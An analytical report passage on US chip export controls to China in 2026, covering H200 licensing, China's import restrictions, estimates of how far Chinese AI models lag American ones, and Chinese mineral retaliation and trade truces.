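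Together these suggest that China would have bought between 3 and 6 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia in 2026. It got about 0.6 million in H200s and smuggled chips, and the total could reach 1 million if all the RTX cards arrive. The shortfall is therefore 2 to 5 million. The net loss is smaller, because Chinese developers with free access to Nvidia's chips would have bought fewer chips from Huawei and rented fewer abroad.

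### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would relax the controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang and a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

McGuire warned that selling H200s to China could largely undo the controls. If Nvidia sold China 3 million of them in 2026, the country would gain more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Four companies could split the chips and each build a data centre nearly three times as large as the biggest then operating, and Chinese labs could close the gap with American models much sooner.

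But sales on that scale would have narrowed the gap in computing power without closing it. Adding 3 million H200s to Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents would have given China 3.9 million, while Nvidia would have had about 20 million left for everyone else. The ratio of new computing power would have fallen from about 25 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Data centres have also grown quickly, so each company's 750,000 H200s would make a site only about two thirds the size of Colossus 2.

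The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2026 didn't allow unrestricted sales anyway. Besides the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, an exporter had to certify that:

- the sale would not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China would stay at or below half of those to customers in the United States;
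- the buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely, and the application would list remote users from China and other restricted countries;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the volume limit would allow just under 1 million H200s. The institute also doubts that anyone could check who was using the chips once they were in China.

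Requiring chips to pass through the United States also allowed Washington to tax them. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, and a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips for testing and pay a 25 percent tariff on them before exporting them to China. This import duty works much like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

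The US government approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, which fits the estimate of just under a million. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not sold any of these chips by mid-May 2026 because Beijing would not let the companies buy them. Trump said that China "chose not to" because it wanted to develop its own chips.

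Brookings gives several reasons for Beijing's refusal. One is industrial policy, as when China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved, even though merchants got worse service. Another is that Chinese officials could expect to lose the H200 once their companies depended on it, given Washington's reversals over the H20. Brookings also argues that Chinese companies no longer need American chips, but that is much less convincing given how much they were willing to pay for them.

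Beijing then relented a little. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should run their models on Chinese chips. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible that month. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

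By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The chips may have piled up there because Hong Kong is one of very few places that satisfy both Washington's rule and Beijing's wish to keep most of them off the mainland. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the new policy covers it, but a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

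The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, however. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Together with the previous quarter's sales of less than $0.9 billion, that amounts to 80,000 to 130,000 chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each. At those prices, 600,000 chips would be worth at least $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or other traders brought them in, or the two people who gave Reuters the number were wrong.

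On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after Washington issued new chip rules and less than a week after Huang resigned, but Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in may be enough to explain the halt.

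### A shortage with two authors

Prices show that Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they got. At the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. If hundreds of thousands of H200s really were sitting in Hong Kong at the time, China's import policy was the immediate cause of that price, because the US government had already agreed to the sales.

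If McGuire's projection of 3 million H200s is the baseline, Washington was responsible for roughly two thirds of the shortfall and Beijing for about one third. The American volume limit ruled out about 2 million chips. Of the remaining million, about 100,000 reached Chinese buyers, and Beijing's restrictions account for most of the other 900,000. Those 900,000 chips would have provided slightly more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

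How much of the reduction in chips is attributed to each government depends on whose restriction is counted first. If Beijing would have admitted only 100,000 or 200,000 H200s whatever Washington allowed, then abolishing the American limit would have let in few additional chips in 2026. Either restriction was enough by itself to keep most of the chips out, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to one government.

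Washington is more clearly responsible for China's limited access to newer chips. It has never licensed the Blackwell generation for China, where sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. Beijing might well refuse those chips too, but it made an exception for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest and Blackwell's advantage is largest. Washington is also responsible for Chinese chipmakers' shortage of foreign memory and tools.

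American policy also helped to bring about Beijing's refusal, by giving Chinese chipmakers a start and making Nvidia look like an unreliable supplier. But the administration that licensed the H200 hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, so it would be odd to count the refusal as a success for that policy. The refusal did keep computing power out of China, but Washington can't rely on it to continue. If the Hong Kong stock is as large as reported, Beijing could approve the imports and add about 600,000 H100 equivalents to the mainland's supply, which is two thirds of what Huawei made in 2026.

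## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI models by a few months, though nobody can prove it. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about three months on general tests and by six or seven months in cybersecurity. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its models would be more than a year behind if computing power alone determined their quality. Either Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage or the tests miss part of the gap, and there is some evidence for both.

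### The gap at the end of 2026

Most published comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run it, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so how far open-weight models lag closed ones is a rough measure of how far China lags the United States.

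In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He took an open model's score, found the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat it, and counted the days since that closed model came out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. The first closed model to score at least that high was Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, which came out 93 days before 3 December 2026.

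Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. That was 52 days after Fable 5.1's release, and it is the fairest measure of how long Moonshot took to catch up. The 93-day figure is the age of Fable 5.1, the American model that Kimi matches, and it will keep growing until a Chinese developer releases something better.

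A lag in days also doesn't show how much the leading models improved over that period. Kimi was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was only 14 points behind Kimi, but that gap corresponds to 84 days. The leading models have been improving faster, so a three-month lag now represents more progress than it used to.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists 157 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April. By October the leading American models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

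The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests on slightly older models and estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Future cyber scores may be a weaker measure of what Chinese developers can do, because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

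Longer-run averages of the lag depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag is about twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones.

| Source | What it covers | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Average up to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
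| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

These estimates don't clearly show whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose by a month, while AISI's estimate fell. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. The study of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. V3 and R1 came out a month apart, so a trend line can slope up or down depending on which one it starts from.

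### What the comparisons leave out

Chinese developers also have closed models, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best ones closed. If so, comparisons based on open-weight models make China look further behind than it is, and the error will grow as more labs stop releasing their best models.

The comparisons also ignore American models that the public can't use, which makes China look closer. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published performance data that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable data on them. I would guess that leaving out the American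 models matters more, since American companies have held back models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April.

High scores on public benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with the best American models. But it came only 13th in a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave models long tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even where the instructions were clear. Together with the longer lag on private tests, this suggests that three months is too low an estimate of the lag in general ability. Six to nine months would fit the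 private tests and the security tests better.

### From computing power to delay

A simple formula shows how large a lag the compute gap should produce. Developers make better models by using more computation and by getting more out of each operation through better algorithms. Effective compute combines the two. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower has 1/R as much as the leader. The leader had the follower's present amount at the point in the past from which growth at rate g has since multiplied it by R, so

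lag in years = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If algorithms triple the value of each operation every year and developers also double the computation they use, g is 6. A tenfold deficit then implies a lag of 2.30 / 1.79, or 1.29 years, which is about 15 months.

The formula can also be used to calculate the deficit, R, from the lag. A lag of three months implies that R is 6 to the power of 0.25, or about 1.6, and a lag of seven months implies that R is about 2.8, both far below ten.

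| Yearly growth of effective compute (g) | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Deficit implied by a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 1.3 |
| 6 | 15 months | 1.6 |
| 12 | 11 months | 1.9 |
| 36 | 8 months | 2.4 |

Nobody knows precisely how fast effective compute grows (g), but no plausible rate would reconcile a tenfold deficit with a lag of only three months. Effective compute would have to grow ten-thousandfold a year.

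A different estimate of R doesn't help much either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That ratio of about 7 implies a lag of 13 months.

The formula makes strong assumptions, though. It treats each country as a single lab, with equally good algorithms and the same share of chips used for training. It also assumes that a model's ability depends only on effective compute. The real lag can be shorter if any of these assumptions is wrong in China's favour.

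### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

National totals of computing power are a poor guide to what a leading lab can use. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Much of it is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or run finished models for customers. If Chinese companies devote a larger share of their chips to training, or if American chips are spread over more competing labs, the gap between the two countries' best labs could be well below tenfold. Rented and smuggled chips narrow the gap, but the estimate of China's computing power already includes them, so they can't explain the mismatch.

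The leading models also need less computation than most outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An H100 running at 40 percent of its theoretical 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so about 29,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and China as a whole has about 4.6 million. A chip shortage on the present scale therefore can't stop a well-funded Chinese lab from training a model with that much computation.

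A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese lab with 90,000 H100 equivalents in one place could perform even three times that many.

Algorithms produced much of the progress that people had credited to chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His fellow Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Seven months earlier, in its case for tighter export controls, Anthropic wrote that most gains had historically come from simply using more computing power. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the balance has shifted recently, but Kaplan's is more relevant to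 judging the controls today.

One example is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Moonshot likewise built K3.1 Pro on its existing K3 model with much more reinforcement learning, and the lag at release fell from 95 days to 64.

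Chip export controls don't stop good algorithms from spreading. In 2017, researchers at Google published an early version of the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, less than 4 percent, which greatly reduces the computation it needs. A lab that learns of such a method from a paper or a new employee saves the work of discovering it.

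The main counterargument is that improving algorithms also takes computing power. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute", because labs find them by running experiments. Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A lab limited to small runs would gain less from the same published idea and might wrongly reject it after a small test. This matters less while Chinese labs can do runs close in size to the American ones, but it would matter a great deal if the largest runs grew too large for them.

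### Training on American models' outputs

A lab can also learn from a stronger model through distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computation because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that produced good answers.

Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close to American labs by exploiting gaps in the export controls and by "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. Its claim that distillation occurs deserves some weight because it can see suspicious patterns of use on its own service. How much distillation helps is less certain, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and wants Washington to act against them, and nobody has published an independent estimate of how far behind those labs would be without it.

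If distillation is important, the lag formula doesn't fit, because the follower's lag would depend mostly on how long it takes to collect answers and train on them after each American release. That lag could stay at a few months even if R doubled. But a lab that relies on copying would find it hard to take the lead, and it can't learn from a model it can't access. American labs that keep their strongest models to themselves may therefore slow their Chinese rivals, regardless of chip controls.

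This also affects what tighter controls could achieve. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that stricter rules would give the country about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With g at 6, an elevenfold deficit implies a lag of 16 months. But the formula also predicts a lag of more than a year at the present deficit, and the measured lag is far shorter. Anthropic's forecast depends at least as much on stopping distillation and the spread of algorithms as on denying China chips.

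### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, became the standard evidence that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about two months, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it is a small part of V3's development cost.

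The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed on the number formats used in AI, but had a slower data link. DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on H800s, therefore shows that the first version of the rules restricted the wrong thing. It is weak evidence about the later rules, which limit arithmetic speed.

V3 was also further from the frontier than its reputation suggests. On the index that *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses, it only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was nearly ten months older. With g at 6, that lag corresponds to a compute deficit of about a factor of 4. R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3, was 130 days behind by Raschka's count. Most of the catching up came from this new training method, which OpenAI had demonstrated a few months before.

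DeepSeek has said that limited access to chips and computing power holds it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its paper on V3.2, in late 2025, DeepSeek blamed the model's narrower knowledge of the world on less training computation. Anthropic cites similar complaints from other Chinese executives, one of whom called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives have an incentive to complain of a shortage, because they want more chips and it gives them an excuse for trailing. Still, DeepSeek's explanation is specific and technically plausible, since a model's store of facts tends to grow with its size and the amount of text it trains on.

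OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1, but has accepted that web pages in its training data could include text written by OpenAI's models. Both accounts are consistent with some indirect learning, and the public evidence is not enough to determine how much it helped.

### Did the controls push China towards open models?

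The controls may have made Chinese developers more efficient and more willing to share. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around major American policy announcements. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a programmer makes before changing it. Weekly forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export-control announcements.

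That difference amounts to about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. It shows more interest in open models but does not measure how good the models became. Jin and colleagues also found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computation, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. This finding is more relevant to whether the controls slowed Chinese models, because such methods would directly reduce the effect of a chip shortage.

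Publishing models can also save chips, because other Chinese labs can build on a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek without repeating the training. Jin and colleagues found that versions improved by outside developers often matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage shrank as models grew, so it probably does little for a lab trying to match the American leaders.

The study reports associations and doesn't claim to prove that the controls caused these changes. Beijing was already promoting open collaboration in 2015. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to give models away, since few foreign customers would have paid for an unknown Chinese model. And any lab facing the high cost of running large models would try to reduce it, as American labs have.

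### Why the effect is hard to prove

Economists can't easily tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI models, because every leading Chinese lab has faced the same chip thresholds, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They have the same problem when estimating the thresholds' costs. They also have little earlier trend to project forward, because ChatGPT came out only a month after the controls began, when there was hardly any record of the gap between American and Chinese chatbots.

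Companies outside China offer only a rough comparison. Amazon designs its own chips and can buy as many from Nvidia as it can afford, yet its Ergo model was 177 days behind the American leaders, almost twice Kimi's lag. European developers can buy Nvidia's chips without restriction, and none has overtaken the best Chinese labs. Access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier, and Chinese labs could be three months behind even without controls. But neither comparison shows what Moonshot or DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

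The gap can also widen without the controls delaying any Chinese model. If Nvidia sells an American lab the chips that a Chinese lab would have bought, the American lab may improve faster. In a comparison of the two countries, this would look like Chinese delay.

The long life of chips also makes the controls' effect harder to judge. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough models on H800s more than a year after BIS banned further sales of them. A restriction may therefore take two years or more to affect the models that users see, and by then BIS has changed the rules again.

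The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. If China would have had k times as much computing power without the controls, they added ln k / ln g years to its lag. Efficient methods don't affect this estimate if Chinese labs would have used them anyway. Without the controls, China might have bought 2 to 5 million more H100 equivalents in 2026 than it did, on top of the 4.6 million it has. That would make k between 1.4 and 2.1, and the added lag between 2.5 and 5 months.

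This range is probably too high. It doesn't account for the Huawei chips that Chinese companies would not have bought if they had had access to Nvidia's, and Beijing itself caused part of the shortfall. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, more chips would have shortened the lag by less than the formula implies. Including the chips that China couldn't buy in earlier years would raise the estimate, but only slightly, because old chips add little computing power compared with those of 2026. A delay of one to four months is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure close to zero.

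Better evidence may come in 2027. Labs that rent many chips abroad could lose access to them after February, the deadline for operators to obtain licences, while labs that rely on Huawei's chips would lose little. If the renting labs' models then improved more slowly than those of the labs using Huawei's chips, the rental rule would be a likely cause.

### Where a shortage would show first

When chips are scarce, a lab will protect its main training run, and it can cut almost everything else first. Benchmarks measure the best model a lab has trained, so the controls should affect other parts of its work before they affect its benchmark scores.

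A lab tests many ideas for each one it uses in a finished model, and these experiments take computing power. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress in AI but describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for research. A lab with a million H100s could do 34 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days, while a lab with 100,000 could do three. Both can train a leading model, but the lab with fewer chips has to choose its experiments far more carefully or wait to see what worked elsewhere.

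**Serving users.** Running a model for millions of people takes chips every day. According to 问舟, K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so a company would need at least 15 H20s with 96 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one copy. A lab without enough chips has to limit use, raise prices or offer a weaker model. None of this lowers its benchmark scores, but it may harm later models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users, which requires many users.

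**Automated research.** AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and a lab with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding system. So far the lag formula has used the same growth rate for both sides. If automated research made the leader's effective compute grow eightfold a year while the follower's grew sixfold, a 1.6-fold deficit would become 2.8-fold within two years, and a three-month lag would become six months.

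It is too early to say whether automated research has begun to speed up AI progress. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and some observers credit AI coding agents. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that the change looks much like the one at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning and coding agents were still too weak to help much. If so, Chinese labs could get the same one-time boost by using that method. If automated research is the cause, they would need many more chips to keep up.

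## How does China retaliate, and who bears that cost?

China retaliates mainly by restricting minerals that foreign factories can't easily buy elsewhere. The most important are the rare earths, 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China had 91 percent of the world's refining capacity for them in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). A mineral restriction is a cost of the chip controls only if they provoked it, and the most damaging one was a response to tariffs.

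### Moves and replies since 2023

| Date | Chinese measure | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ban on Micron memory in critical infrastructure | Chip controls |
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | Chip controls, including allied ones |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Chip controls |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Tariffs |
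| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules that also cover foreign-made goods | Affiliates rule, among other disputes |
| August 2026 | Tighter controls on drone parts, sanctions on six US entities | Telecoms and forced-labour measures |
| November 2026 | Threat of unspecified countermeasures | Remote-access rule |

Beijing usually justifies these measures on grounds of national security, so the main evidence of what triggered them is their timing. China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker, on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its own controls on chipmaking equipment. The regulator published no evidence of a flaw in Micron's products. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from South Korean or Chinese companies. China announced its export licence requirements for gallium and germanium three days after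 the Netherlands published its equipment controls. Gallium is used in radar and fast chargers, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre.

China's December 2024 ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States is the clearest case of retaliation. China announced it on 3 December, the day after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. China also forbade companies in other countries to pass the minerals on to American buyers, much as the United States restricts resale of its chips.

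China has also filed a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that commercial chips fall outside trade law's national security exception. The complaint has had little effect. The WTO's appeals body has had no judges for years, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing.

Accounts differ on why China introduced its rare-earth licences in April 2025. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, presents them as retaliation for American chip restrictions, while Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) treats them as part of that year's tariff escalation. The dates support Reuters, since China announced the licences on 4 April, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world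 and several days before Washington told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. Also on 4 April, China put 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", barring them from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

An American export control set off the next round. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, according to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The rule was meant to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent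 of the value. It also added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Rules this detailed take longer than nine days to write, so Beijing had probably prepared them in advance and waited for an occasion to use them. American port fees on Chinese ships, due to start that month, were another grievance.

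Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce at Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and it took effect in November. China suspended the October rules and the mineral ban of December 2024, but kept the April licence requirements for seven rare earths. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and lowered its tariffs. The deal didn't cover the performance thresholds for AI chips.

During the truce, Beijing answered new American chip measures more mildly than other new restrictions. In June 2026, after BIS moved against chip "regulatory loopholes", China's commerce ministry called on Washington to correct its practices, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but announced no countermeasure. Two months later it imposed countermeasures because American regulators had restricted Chinese telecoms firms, testing laboratories, drones and routers,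 and Washington had added over 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the additions came the day after a call between the two countries' trade negotiators. Some of the Chinese measures mirrored the American ones. For example, China suspended factory inspections by American certification firms, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

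On 9 November 2026 the United States and China extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. According to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026), the measures China has suspended include a 24 percent tariff, controls on certain minerals, port fees, and sanctions on five units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date.

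A week later BIS issued its rule on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. As of early December, Beijing did not appear to have taken the countermeasures it promised.

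The Shenzhen meeting did not resolve the disputes over chips or minerals. China's official account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI and chip controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

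### Why leverage wears out

Political scientists call this kind of pressure weaponised interdependence. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, note that many global networks grow unevenly, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government can gather information from what passes through a hub, or cut an adversary off from it, if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. They call cutting an adversary off the chokepoint effect.

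China has dominated rare-earth refining for decades, but it passed a general export control law only in 2020. Its October 2025 export rules on foreign-made goods resemble the American ones.

Economists have since modelled how targets respond. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a dominant country, or hegemon, threatens to withhold goods unless foreign firms and governments do what it wants. A target gives in only if complying costs less than losing the goods. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore

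power = value to the target with access − value to the target without access

The hegemon wants this gap to be wide, so it tries to make others use its products and neglect their own. Other governments anticipate this and, before any threat arrives, subsidise home alternatives or limit purchases from the hegemon. They accept a worse deal today to be less exposed later. Beijing's chip subsidies and its limits on H200 purchases both fit this pattern.

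Power also falls quickly once a target has even a small alternative. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) argues that a supplier with 95 percent of a market has far more power than one with 85 percent. A standard production function of the kind they use shows why. If a country buys a share s of some input from one supplier and loses it, the cost of the input rises by a factor of

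(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. With σ at 3, an illustrative value, losing a supplier with 95 percent of the market multiplies the cost by 4.5. At 85 percent the factor is 2.6, and at 60 percent it is 1.6. China's 91 percent of refining gives 3.3. New refineries elsewhere that took only ten points of that share would reduce the factor to 2.3.

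Japan has tested part of this theory. After China held back rare-earth shipments in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and found ways to use less rare earth material. Its dependence on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. With σ still at 3, the formula implies that a cutoff would then raise costs by 58 percent instead of 216 percent. But the reduction took more than a decade, and Japan still got almost all of its heavier rare earths, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, from China.

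Clayton and colleagues used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by doing more research at home. Most Western firms reported complying with American demands. This method can detect threats that never appear in trade data, but it depends on what managers and analysts choose to mention.

Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by committing to use its power sparingly, because other countries then have less reason to stop relying on it. That advice fits the affiliates rule or the tariffs better than the chip thresholds. The thresholds deny China Nvidia's best chips no matter how China behaves, so it would have a strong reason to build its own even if the United States were completely predictable. The model also allows only one country to make threats, so it can't explain an exchange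 of threats between countries that each have something the other needs.

### What makes a truce hold

A small game can. Suppose each government chooses whether to keep the truce or escalate, and the numbers give the gain or loss compared with a truce that both keep. The first number in each cell is for the United States. (The values are invented, and only their order matters at first.)

| | China keeps the truce | China escalates |
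|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the truce** | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| **United States escalates** | +2, −4 | −3, −3 |

If China keeps the truce, the United States gains 2 by escalating, for example by closing a gap in the chip controls without losing any Chinese magnets. If China escalates, the United States loses 3 by escalating too and 4 by doing nothing. Escalating is better for the United States in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both therefore escalate and lose 3, though both would prefer the truce.

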